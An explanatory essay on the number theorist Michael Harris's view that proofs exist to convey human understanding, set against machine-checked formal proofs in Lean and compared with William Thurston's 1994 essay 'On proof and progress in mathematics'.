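# Michael Harris on mathematical proof: human understanding and machine certification

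## Who is Michael Harris, and what does it mean for a machine to certify a proof?

Michael Harris (born 1954) is an American number theorist at Columbia University. For more than a decade he has also written about what mathematicians value in their work and how that is affected when computers do part of it. He holds that a proof matters because it carries understanding from one person to another, and that a computer's guarantee of correctness does not supply that understanding. People who build and use proof-checking software have replied to him, sometimes heatedly. Since November 2026 the argument has had a famous test case in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof's author released it as computer code without a readable paper.

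Harris works on the Langlands program, a web of conjectured links between number theory and the study of symmetry. He and Richard Taylor proved one of its central statements, the local Langlands conjecture for groups of matrices, in a book-length proof. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page *Michael H. Harris*, he also initiated the proof of the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of points on an elliptic curve (given by a certain kind of cubic equation) modulo a prime varies from one prime to another.

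Harris developed his view of proof over several works. Much of his book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015) concerns a related dispute, with people who defend mathematics as useful without asking from whose point of view. He focused on machine checking in a June 2019 column for Quanta Magazine, *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019), and again in a January 2021 talk. The talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (Harris, 2021), asked what it would mean for a computer's seal of approval to become compulsory. When Quanta turned down a later column, he started the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner* sooner than he had planned. In its first post, *zeroth day* (Harris, 2021), he argued that if computers change mathematics as much as enthusiasts expect, they will also change its goals, so nobody can use the current standards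 of mathematics to settle whether the result is "better". The Boston Review essay "Knowledge Collapse" (2026) combines these arguments with the history of computer proof and the commercial interests behind AI mathematics.

Harris described his reaction to formalization, the work of translating ordinary mathematics into a language that software can check, as "boredom". He was answering some users of Lean, the proof-checking program most popular with mathematicians, who thought he was frightened of computers. In the same reply, *Replies to my fan mail* (Harris, 2022), he had no objection to other people enjoying formalization, and he agreed with one of his critics, Anne Baanen, that it is different from formalism, a doctrine about what a proof *is*. Harris objects to formalism, and his argument does not depend on the software making mistakes, so one can grant from the start that it works very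 well.

### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

An ordinary proof is prose with formulas in it, and its author leaves out whatever a competent reader can fill in, while a formal proof leaves nothing out. Harris listed the requirements for a formal proof in the Quanta Magazine column. It is a list of statements that begins with axioms or, because starting from the axioms every time is hopeless in practice, with theorems already proved. Each further statement follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, and the last is the theorem being proved.

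A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is short enough to give whole. Write S(n) for "the number after n", so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Take two axioms about addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Then:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). This is the second axiom, with S(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0). This is the first axiom, with S(0) for x.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). This is line 1 again, with S(0) in place of S(0) + 0, a swap that line 2 permits.

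Line 3 is the theorem. A clerk who had never heard of numbers could check all three lines by comparing the shapes of the symbols, so a computer can too. If line 3 had ended in S(0), the comparison would have failed only at that line.

Harris gives another example in his Boston Review essay, an argument circulating among mathematicians: people said AI would never solve the board game Go, AlphaZero solved it, Go is a game, mathematics is a game too, and therefore AI will solve mathematics. Harris rewrites this in symbols, with M for mathematics, and remarks that M might as well stand for "monkey", since only the syntax counts. The symbols make it clear that the argument lacks the premise that what holds for one game holds for every other, so the conclusion does not follow. Harris readily credits formalism for showing this. Ignoring meaning makes the method good at catching bad arguments, but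 the method also ignores meaning when it approves good ones, so the clerk who approves line 3 has not learned that one and one make two.

A proof assistant is software that carries out this sort of check on real mathematics. A user of Lean normally has a proof in mind and types it in Lean's language. The program lists what remains to be shown, flags the parts it cannot process, and checks every inference with a small core of trusted code called the kernel. Definitions and earlier theorems come from a shared library, Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and Lean's best-known advocate, said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that he treats the program like an undergraduate who "makes a fuss when I'm not sufficiently precise". For instance, Lean rejects the intuitive argument that the derivative of sine is cosine, an example Harris takes from Buzzard.

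The translation can be very laborious. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and thirteen co-authors finished formalizing the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups whose published proof of 1963 runs to 255 pages. The work took six years and about 150,000 lines in another proof assistant, Coq. Along the way they found small gaps and misstatements, all of which they could fix by routine means. People who do this work often say that they learn from it. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, whom Harris quotes in the Boston Review essay, finds that it reveals how much "invisible mathematics" a proof on paper conceals. So formalization is more than clerical work, but someone who hears only that the program accepted the proof gains none of the understanding that comes from translating it.

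That second person does get machine certification, a program's confirmation that a formal proof is valid. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes four questions that Buzzard posted in November 2026 for judging any such claim: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can settle the second and third largely by itself, and a separately written checker is good protection against the fourth. The first needs a person who knows what mathematicians mean by the informal statement and can read the formal one and the definitions it rests on. These are usually short, and that person doesn't need to read the proof. If all four questions are answered satisfactorily, a certificate is stronger evidence of correctness than a referee's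 report.

### Checking a proof and finding one

All of this concerns checking proofs that somebody already has. Finding a proof is a different task, though the two are easy to confuse because the same news stories tend to feature both. A checker determines whether a finished proof is valid, which requires no ideas. Finding a proof requires choosing among endlessly many valid steps. Someone could derive true equations from the two axioms above forever (0 + 0 = 0, then S(0) + 0 = S(0), and so on) without reaching a statement that anyone wanted.

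People found the proof of the odd order theorem, and a computer checked it. In 2016 three computer scientists, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, used computers both to find a proof and to check it. They asked whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all get the same colour. Their search program found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. The proof was 200 terabytes long, and the three published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others could reproduce and check it. When a language model answers a mathematical question in ordinary prose, it produces a proof that a computer has found but no computer has checked.

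For a long time, advocates of using computers to check proofs made only modest claims about computers' ability to find them. Buzzard (2021) noted that proof assistants could already handle the *statement* of the Riemann hypothesis, but promised to eat his hat if a computer came up with a proof all by itself within the decade. The proof that arrived five years later took the mathematician Levent Alpöge months of work with Anthropic's model Claude, so Buzzard's prediction perhaps still holds technically. That defence is not very comfortable, because, as Torres records, OpenAI had released 377 results the month before, most of them from a single prompt.

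Harris treats finding proofs and checking them as separate parts of one project, and he sees why they have become linked. A language model can write a fluent argument that is wrong, and a proof assistant will reject it. The combination matters more for his purposes than either part. When people find a proof and a computer checks it, at least one person understood the argument before the software ran, but once software does both jobs, nobody need have understood it. In the 2021 talk, Harris imagined a future in which the author and the machine are the same individual and no one else has to understand the proof, and he asked whether that would matter.

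### From the Four Color Theorem to Flyspeck

The question is older than language models. Pure mathematicians first used computers to gather evidence, and hardly anyone objected. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer studied cubic equations on a Cambridge machine with 5 kilobytes of memory. The results led them to a conjecture that Harris, in the Boston Review essay, still ranks as computing's most consequential contribution to pure mathematics. The computer helped them work out what might be true, but proving it was still left to people.

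That changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. They reduced the problem to 1,936 particular maps and used about 1,200 hours of computing time to verify that each had the required property. People had designed the argument, and the computer did a calculation within it that no one could do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting the result meant changing the meaning of the word "proof". According to Harris, though, nobody seriously doubted that the argument was correct; mathematicians were bothered that it didn't add to their understanding. For the British mathematician Frank Bonsall, the essential element of a proof was "our own personal understanding", which no one could achieve "if part of the argument is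 hidden away in a box".

The box is a slightly misleading image, because it suggests that opening it would solve the problem. If Appel and Haken had given Bonsall a printout of every case, he could have checked every map and still had no better idea why the answer is four. The box also does not hold the whole proof, since a person can follow the idea of reducing the problem to 1,936 maps. Bonsall's complaint is about the part that consists only of cases, and a better check does not address it. Gonthier's later formal proof of the Four Color Theorem removed any worry about errors in the calculation, but it did not provide the explanation Bonsall wanted.

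The worry about errors was serious for the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with the help of a graduate student, Samuel Ferguson, and a program of more than 100,000 lines. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most respected journal in the field, assigned a team of referees, who warned that they lacked the resources to vouch for the code. After years of effort the referees gave up, exhausted, and the journal published the proof anyway.

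Hales found this unsatisfactory, and in 2003 he launched a project to formalize the whole proof, the pen-and-paper parts as well as the calculations. He named it Flyspeck because the word contains the initials of "formal", "proof" and "Kepler". He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, nine years ahead of schedule. Hales told *New Scientist* that the referees' opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer mattered.

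Harris quotes that remark with evident distaste, and adds in the Boston Review essay that no one claimed the exercise had made anybody wiser. But Hales was talking about correctness, and he was right about that. Human referees had already failed to establish correctness, so Flyspeck did not displace any understanding they had reached. Hales's remark doesn't cover the rest of a referee's job, which includes judging whether a proof explains its theorem and whether its method might work on another problem, and a formal proof can be complete without helping anyone judge either.

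In November 2026 the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in a statement that Slashdot quoted in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). A number theorist who trusts that statement can now cite the theorem and drop the word "assuming" from any result that depended on it. But the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and she has no paper to read. Harris and his critics disagree about what a reader still lacks when she knows, on excellent authority, that a proof is valid.

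## What does Harris think a proof is for, and why is checking not enough?

Harris answers with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the most famous proof in his field. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles closed it a year later with his former student Richard Taylor. Harris wrote his Quanta Magazine column after two logicians told him of ways to enhance this proof, including having a computer check it. Some of their colleagues could not understand why number theorists weren't interested. Harris replied that such proposals rest on a misunderstanding of what number theorists value in the proof, and he began with an outline of it.

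### Five steps and ten versions

The proof only needs to rule out solutions whose exponent is an odd prime p. It assumes that such a solution exists and turns it into a series of other objects.

- (A) A supposed solution: three positive whole numbers with aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ.
- (B) An elliptic curve. Gerhard Frey pointed out in 1985 that the solution would give the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Its discriminant, a number that is zero only when the cubic has a repeated root, is 16(abc)²ᵖ, which is suspiciously close to a perfect p-th power.
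- (C) A Galois representation. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, and this object records how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle certain points on the curve.
- (D) A modular form, a highly symmetric function that Harris describes as a two-dimensional generalization of sine and cosine. Its coefficients match counts of the curve's solutions modulo each prime. Two whole numbers, its weight and its level, specify the symmetry.
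- (E) A modular form of weight 2 and level 2. Ken Ribet proved that one can strike a prime from the level of (D) if it divides the discriminant to a power that is a multiple of p. For Frey's curve this removes every prime except 2.

Mathematicians can count the relevant forms, called cusp forms, for any weight and level, and there are none of weight 2 and level 2. So (E) does not exist, and neither do (D), (C), (B) and (A). In 1985 the link from (C) to (D) was only a conjecture. Wiles spent seven years proving as much of it as the argument needed.

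In the autumn of 2016 ten mathematicians met in Princeton and proved a similar link in a new setting. Harris is sure that if each of them had written out Wiles's proof as a chain of deductions, they would have produced ten different chains, and each would rightly have called their own chain Wiles's proof. He concludes that the published proof is the "point of departure for an open-ended dialogue", not "a self-contained artifact".

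Harris never ran this experiment, but the result he expects is very plausible. It would mean that "Wiles's proof" does not name a single text, but it would not mean that formal checking misses the point. All ten versions, if correct, could be expanded into formal proofs, and a formalist who thinks a correct argument must have a formal counterpart need not think there is only one. But the formalist can't easily explain why the ten count as the same proof. Two of the formal versions might have almost no lines in common, and somebody might find a valid formal proof of the theorem that no number theorist would call Wiles's. A number theorist would recognize Wiles's proof by looking for the route from (A) to (E). The ten in Princeton also needed to know more than that Wiles's proof was valid, because they had to work out which of its ideas would still work in the new setting.

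In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced an eleventh version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and people's only mathematical input was an occasional instruction about priorities. Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof, ran the checks himself. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he identified Claude's source as a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, the kind of recognition Harris had described. He added that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and most number theorists were 100% sure. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said the achievement "hardly caused a stir".

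Harris was right about his colleagues' indifference, but he chose an example that favours his argument, because experts have been over this proof for thirty years. A certificate is far more useful for papers that have had much less scrutiny, and those papers are why Buzzard is excited about formalization. They include some in the Langlands program, Harris's own field, where authors may rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

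Even for Fermat's Last Theorem, the dialogue depends heavily on trust. In a discussion of the column on the Lean users' forum, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive's *quanta article* (2019), Buzzard reported that he had asked many number theorists, including Wiles, whether they understood all of the proof, and that they all said no. In the same discussion, Johan Commelin asked Harris, "can't we have both?", meaning the certified artifact and the open-ended dialogue. The column doesn't rule that out, and mathematicians now have both for Fermat's Last Theorem.

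### The Central Dogma and the standard view

In a January 2022 essay in Silicon Reckoner, Harris named the doctrine he opposes the Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism, after Francis Crick's central dogma of molecular biology. It holds that only a formal proof is a proof, and that a theorem is the last line of a formal proof. Harris's main example comes from Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote that an ordinary mathematical claim is a theorem "if and only if" its translation into a formal language has a formal proof. Philosophers call this the standard view.

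The "if" half is that a formal proof is enough. Harris hardly disputes this, though he dislikes the picture of a proof as something one has "got", and he warns that in twenty years a proof in one of today's formal languages may be no more readable than a Betamax cassette. The "only if" half is that every correct proof could in principle be made formal.

Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, defends the standard view by considering what happens when someone doubts a proof. The doubter asks what a term means or why a step follows, the author answers, and the doubter may then question the answer. Avigad's account of correctness therefore also involves a dialogue, but if the proof is correct, the dialogue must end at steps that nobody disputes, which logicians know how to write formally.

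Avigad then raises a difficulty for his own position, which is how a referee who has never seen the formal proof can vouch that one exists. A reader who judges each step correctly 99% of the time will get through a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, and a formal proof may have many thousands. Avigad answers that mathematicians have ways of working that make their judgments robust. That is a good answer, but it doesn't settle what correctness is, because those ways of working would be just as useful if correctness were something other than the existence of a formal proof.

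In his 2021 talk, Harris complained instead that philosophers concentrate on validity, which is "almost always a routine matter for mathematicians", and have little to say about the qualities that mathematicians find hard to judge. He said that mathematicians hope a proof is valid, but praise it for being beautiful, helping them understand or opening new perspectives. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophical paper that places Harris in a tradition running back to George Pólya, goes further and treats formal correctness as secondary to what a proof is for. None of this contradicts Avigad's sentence about when a statement is a theorem, since a person can accept that sentence and still think that most theorems aren't worth proving.

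Harris's more careful objection depends on a distinction between a value and a point of view. Finding formal proofs satisfying is a value, which other people need not share. It becomes a point of view when it is supposed to bind everyone, so that a mathematician who ignores it is making a mistake. Harris accepts formalism as a value, but he was alarmed that money was turning it into a point of view. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had just given Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics and predicted that its "paradigm" would transform journals and peer review.

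Avigad was a poor target for this criticism. His sentence was about what correctness amounts to "whether or not a mathematician reading a proof would characterize" it that way, so he wasn't reporting what mathematicians think they do. Harris had called the sentence "militant" and "unsubstantiated", but in a later footnote he withdrew "militant" and apologized for misrepresenting Avigad's intentions. He kept "unsubstantiated" only if Avigad meant to describe how mathematics actually works, rather than give a philosopher's reconstruction of it. The footnote refers readers to a follow-up post, "Best to equivocate on professional norms", for the details. After that concession, the remaining quarrel is mostly about Hoskinson.

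Harris answered other complaints from some Lean users in *Replies to my fan mail*. Filippo Nuccio objected that he had no right to say what "pure mathematicians" in general find valuable, and Harris agreed. A computer scientist who signed as Mac wanted mathematics to follow from its principles by logic, not by "rhetorical consensus". Harris replied that philosophers have never managed to separate logic from rhetoric, but this is too hasty, because a proof assistant separates valid steps from merely persuasive ones every time it runs. Anne Baanen asked how the dispute differed from the one between L. E. J. Brouwer and David Hilbert over the foundations of mathematics a century earlier. Harris said that leading mathematicians of that time believed they faced a crisis, whereas formalization was "a marginal concern", a description that was fair in 2022 but no longer is.

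### Theorem 2.5.6

Harris proposes that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics", which mathematicians then use to find new rigorous proofs. A heuristic here is an informal principle that mathematicians use to judge what should be true and why, without proving it.

Harris was leafing through a new preprint when he read that something in it contradicted "Harris's Theorem 2.5.6", which he had published more than thirty years before. He opened his old paper and found "a jumble of symbols" whose meaning he had forgotten. The preprint was no easier to follow, since its argument ran to nearly a hundred pages and relied on more than a hundred other publications. But one claim about unitary representations looked wrong to him. These are ways for a group of symmetries to act on a space without changing lengths. Mathematicians classify them by numerical parameters, and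 a basic principle for the group in question is that one parameter stays within fixed bounds, but the preprint allowed it to grow without limit.

Harris had begun writing to one of the authors when he noticed that they could have cited the basic principle instead of his theorem. He realized that he had misread them and that they agreed with him. They had assumed the opposite of what they wanted to prove and cited his theorem to show that this led to an absurd conclusion.

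The story fits his proposal well. Harris had forgotten the proof of Theorem 2.5.6 but remembered the principle, which let him correct his mistake. The story fits less well with what he had said in Paris in June 2019, when he debated Buzzard and another Lean user, Patrick Massot. By Buzzard's account in the Zulip Chat Archive, Harris argued there that his papers were just stories and that he wasn't claiming to prove anything. If that were so, a contradiction would hardly have made him panic. Harris calls the theorem a "sentinel", and it could only serve as one because he had proved it. Lean would also have spared him the panic, because it lists the assumptions in force at each step and would have shown the false one beside the absurd conclusion, though it would not have shown him why an unbounded parameter is absurd.

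Harris allowed that an AI might be trained to read the whole preprint and recognize a proof by contradiction. He found it "more difficult to imagine" one getting there by common sense, as he had. He compared the task to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of questions like this: a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big, so what was too big? (Change "big" to "small" and the answer changes.)

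That expectation has not held up. Current language models answer such questions easily, and while formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude did something very like what Harris did. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces some of its reasoning. On the eighth day, while examining a test case, Claude misremembered a number as 1. It noticed that a standard formula did not fit that value, recalled a related fact about two special curves, and corrected the number to 2. The excerpts show that a model can use background knowledge to notice that something is wrong, but not how often such checks succeed, because Claude chose most of them itself and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them.

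Harris has moved on to the question of why language models can do mathematics at all, which he discusses in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (Silicon Reckoner, August 2026). He likes the suggestion that human language already contains logic, but he also suspects that mathematicians have done more of the training than the companies disclose. Tony Feng, a mathematician who has trained such models, told him that people overestimate mathematicians' role in the training.

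### Will checking become compulsory?

In his 2021 talk, Harris compared formalization with typesetting. Mathematicians once gave their manuscripts to technical typists. Then publishers began to expect LaTeX files, the typists' job disappeared, and mathematicians did the work themselves. Harris feared that journals would likewise demand machine-checkable proofs and leave the painstaking part of refereeing to software. He thought mathematics might then reach the point where only a proof's author needs to understand it.

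In 2011 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who worked on new foundations for formal mathematics, predicted that within five years no serious journal would accept a paper without a formal verification. Journals were still accepting such papers in 2016, and ten years later they still do not generally require formal proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote only that it expected formal proofs to become common alongside papers, and added that they should not replace an exposition people can understand.

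Voevodsky's forecast failed at a time when formalizing a serious paper could take years. Now that an AI system can write the Lean code, a journal could ask for a formal proof without giving the author much extra work, which weakens Harris's complaint about labour. His worry about understanding becomes more pressing, because an author could supply the proof without learning anything from producing it. Harris has not been consistent about how much compulsory formalization would matter. In *Replies to my fan mail* he wrote that it would be as irrelevant to the content of mathematics as LaTeX, though more disruptive to "the train of thought".

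By August 2026 Harris was wondering whether to stipulate that nobody may formalize his future papers, since he finds formalization of research "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". Thomas Hales, who had led the Flyspeck project, told him this was irresponsible and would set an example that would end in collapsing bridges and crashing aircraft. Harris thought that extremely unlikely, and he is surely right about papers in the Langlands program. But the stipulation fails his own test, because if formalizing is a value that others may enjoy, a reader who formalizes one of his theorems does him no harm. He admitted that he couldn't enforce the stipulation and meant it mainly to make the point that people can still decide how mathematics develops.

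### Does the formal version mean the same thing?

In the 2021 talk, Harris quotes Stephanie Dick, a historian of computing, who wrote that theorem-proving software gave existing mathematical ideas "new and different meaning". Harris asks, "Did the meaning change?" If it did, a certificate for the formal version might not confirm the understanding that the readable proof conveys.

The final statement is the easiest part to compare, but someone still has to check it. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Jireh Loreaux, a Lean user, posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a hidden line that makes every power equal to 1. The equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the theorem is trivially true. To guard against this kind of trick, Anthropic had a separate program confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's shared library.

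The steps in between are harder. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Claude's proof with the papers behind it. In the 1995 exposition, an elliptic curve is modular if it satisfies any of several equivalent conditions, one of which is that there is a geometric map onto it from another curve. Claude's definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the counts of solutions, and Asher did not find a theorem in the code that connects this to the geometric map. Other results in Claude's proof cover only Frey's curve, while the papers treat a more general case. Asher found no mathematical error, and the final theorem is the right one, but a reader who wanted the geometry would have to go back to the exposition. So the answer to Harris's question is that the meaning of the steps can change without affecting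 the theorem, and that one finds such changes by reading both versions.

People who have formalized mathematics themselves have a strong reply to Harris. In 2019 Buzzard said of undergraduates that they first understand something, then formalize it, "and then they really understand it". Emily Riehl makes a similar point when she speaks of the "invisible mathematics" that formalization reveals. The best evidence comes from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist. In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to check a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen, because he had small lingering doubts about its proof. Commelin led the effort, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and within six months the team had verified the part that worried Scholze. He then wrote on Buzzard's blog that he had learned what makes the proof work. Formalizing some convex geometry had led him to see that the argument turns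 a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

Scholze's remark describes the kind of understanding Harris says a proof is for, and Scholze gained it from a formalization. Harris prefers to quote a different remark, in which Scholze says he cares most about definitions, one of which took him years to find. The two remarks are compatible. Scholze learned something because he spent months answering questions from people who were trying to make his proof explicit, so the experiment was also a dialogue of the kind Harris prizes.

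Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem involved no such conversation between mathematicians. Some of Harris's old opponents now worry about this too. In May 2026, in Category Theory Zulip's *AI and formalization* (2026), the mathematician John Baez described a heated discussion, in which Massot was heavily involved, about AI companies formalizing famous results in ways that people "can't easily understand or benefit from". Buzzard is continuing his own Fermat project. He promised his funders a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one, because "they will feel that their job is done".

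## How close is Harris's view to Thurston's "On proof and progress in mathematics"?

In the Boston Review essay, Harris takes the "classic formulation" of his view of proof from William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1993) said that mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, though he conceded that this "may sound almost circular".

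Thurston's 1994 essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned in 1993 that mathematicians were mixing speculation with proof. They argued that a famous mathematician could announce a theorem with only a sketch of the argument, collect the credit, and leave others no reason to fill in the details. Thurston was one of their examples. Hanna and Larvor point out in *As Thurston Says?* that this came close to accusing him of taking honours he had not earned. So he had a personal stake in arguing that mathematicians contribute more than finished proofs.

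### A different question

Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He refused to start from "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" because he thought anyone who did so was already assuming that there is one settled theory and practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems. He noted that people new to computers often print out the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for the list because they wanted understanding. He also attributed the dispute over the Four Color Theorem to a desire for understanding, as Harris later would.

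Thurston was arguing against what he called the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start from some basic structures and axioms and try to settle a list of important questions about them by deduction. He objected that the model doesn't explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn had added speculation, which supplies conjectures, but he thought they were still describing a production quota. He would measure success by whether people can think about mathematics more clearly and effectively.

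His main illustration is the derivative, which he describes in seven ways. For the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6, they come out like this:

- Infinitesimal: if x grows by a tiny amount h, then x² grows by 6h + h², and the ratio of the two changes is 6 + h, or practically 6.
- Symbolic: the rule for x² gives 2x, which is 6.
- Logical: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that whenever 0 < |h| < δ, that ratio differs from 6 by less than ε. (The difference is exactly |h|, so δ = ε will do.)
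- Geometric: the tangent line has slope 6.
- Rate: a car that has covered t² metres after t seconds is doing 6 metres per second when t = 3.
- Approximation: the best straight-line estimate of x² near 3 is 9 + 6h.
- Microscopic: under stronger and stronger magnification, the curve looks more and more like a line of slope 6.

Thurston meant these as ways of thinking, and he warned that the differences between them start to "evaporate" once somebody translates them into formal definitions. The example supports this. A proof assistant can use the logical version most directly, to check that 6 is right, but a student has to get the 6 from one of the others first. Thurston adds that the list never ends, and gives a 37th entry, about flat connections and cotangent bundles, that most people who can differentiate x² wouldn't understand. That entry is precise, though, so a formal description can also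 be a new insight for someone who is ready for it.

### Why mathematics is reliable

As a graduate student, Thurston was suspicious of his colleagues' reliance on results that nobody had written down. But when he asked about them, someone would explain the proof or send him to a person who could. He also came across published theorems that people in the field knew to be false. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is held in the minds of a community and that the documents "were not really primary". He argued that people are bad at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at sensing where it is weak, so the reliability of mathematics comes mostly from their thinking critically about ideas.

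Harris says much the same when he calls a published proof the start of a dialogue. Thurston used the same example, Wiles's proof, which he said experts had come to believe because of its main ideas. Thurston wrote this in October 1993, a year before Wiles closed the gap in the proof. The experts turned out to be right, but their confidence in the main ideas had not helped them find the gap.

Thurston was far more favorable to formal proof than Harris. He thought computer formalization "a very big but very worthwhile project" that would simplify and clarify mathematics, and he expected interactive programs for it to become part of mathematicians' ordinary working environment. He also thought it would be very hard, because people would have to agree on a huge number of interlocking definitions, rewrite old papers from scratch, and spend much of their time on "international standards commissions".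 So he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, and said that mathematicians had good human ways of checking validity.

Hanna and Larvor reply that this is "no longer true, if it ever was". Their example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which few people outside his circle understood well enough to judge. They also observe that nobody denies the importance of understanding. Thurston's essay was distinctive for its further claim that rigorous checking *depends* on understanding, because no one could referee his work before learning the ideas in it. A proof assistant removes that dependence, since it can certify a proof that nobody understands. That leaves Thurston's value judgement about understanding, which is the part of his case that Harris uses.

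### Foliations and geometrization

Thurston backs this judgement with two stories from his own career. The first concerns foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat as pages divide a book. He started working on them as a graduate student and quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems, including one that determines exactly which spaces have a foliation. He published the most important ones and built up a backlog of others. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field. They advised one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. Students stopped entering the field, and fairly soon he left too.

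Thurston denied that the subject had run out of good questions. He blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers had and made cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He also blamed his assumption that his colleagues wanted answers. They wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems of their own, because credit matters in the profession. Two decades later he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what had been the state of the art in those years.

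Thurston approached his next subject differently. He proposed what is now called the geometrization conjecture, that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind has a geometric structure, and a few years later he proved it for a large class of these spaces known as Haken manifolds. Hardly any topologists knew the hyperbolic geometry he was using, so he taught a course, wrote notes in which he tried to convey how he actually thought, and sent instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts.

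Thurston also wrote papers with substantial parts of the proof, and got almost no response to them. But he had been slow to publish all the theorems he knew how to prove, which left others room to find their own proofs and get credit for them, and the field flourished. He decided that people had needed his "ways of thinking" more than his proof. He doubted that anyone would prove the full conjecture by extending his argument, and Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03 by a very different method.

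These stories are the best evidence in the essay, because nobody much doubted the theorems in either case, yet people left one field while the other grew. They don't show that understanding alone made the difference, because with geometrization Thurston both explained more and left more for others to prove. Perhaps the students would have abandoned foliations even if his papers had been well written, because he would still have proved the best theorems himself.

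### Harris's gift economy

Thurston and Harris both start from the pleasure of doing mathematics. Thurston wrote that there is "a real joy in doing mathematics", and Harris quotes Pierre Deligne, who chose research when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Harris then bases an economic argument on this pleasure that Thurston never made. In his Boston Review essay, he describes mathematics as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour, an idea from Marx that means work belonging to the person who does it. He argues that mathematics is also a gift economy, because proofs, diagrams and definitions have to be free for anyone to use, and "otherwise they don't count as mathematics".

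He thinks AI companies threaten both. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water. In January 2026 the firm Handshake AI offered mathematicians in Harris's department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labour, because the results would belong to whichever company commissioned them. His title, "Knowledge Collapse", comes from a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which relying too heavily on AI can eventually destroy all human knowledge. He thinks the more immediate danger for mathematics is that plausible machine-written papers will overwhelm peer review.

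This argument needs premises that Thurston doesn't supply, since a company can publish a lucid proof and a professor can keep one private. Harris also goes too far when he makes sharing part of the definition of mathematics. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered the encryption method now known as RSA, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. It was surely mathematics during those years, but outsiders couldn't learn from it or build on it. This weaker point is enough for most of what Harris wants.

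Thurston's account of the mathematical economy is less flattering than Harris's. He described a "fiercely competitive system" that rewards people with credit for theorems. That is compatible with a gift economy, since people who give a lot away often gain prestige. But his experience with foliations is awkward for Harris, because he gave the field many theorems and mathematicians left it. He also doesn't support Harris's dislike of formalization. He explored mathematical questions by computer for long stretches of his career and helped develop new ways of communicating mathematics at the Geometry Center, including a video called "Not Knot". He died in 2012, before AI companies took much interest in mathematics, so nobody knows what he would have thought of them.

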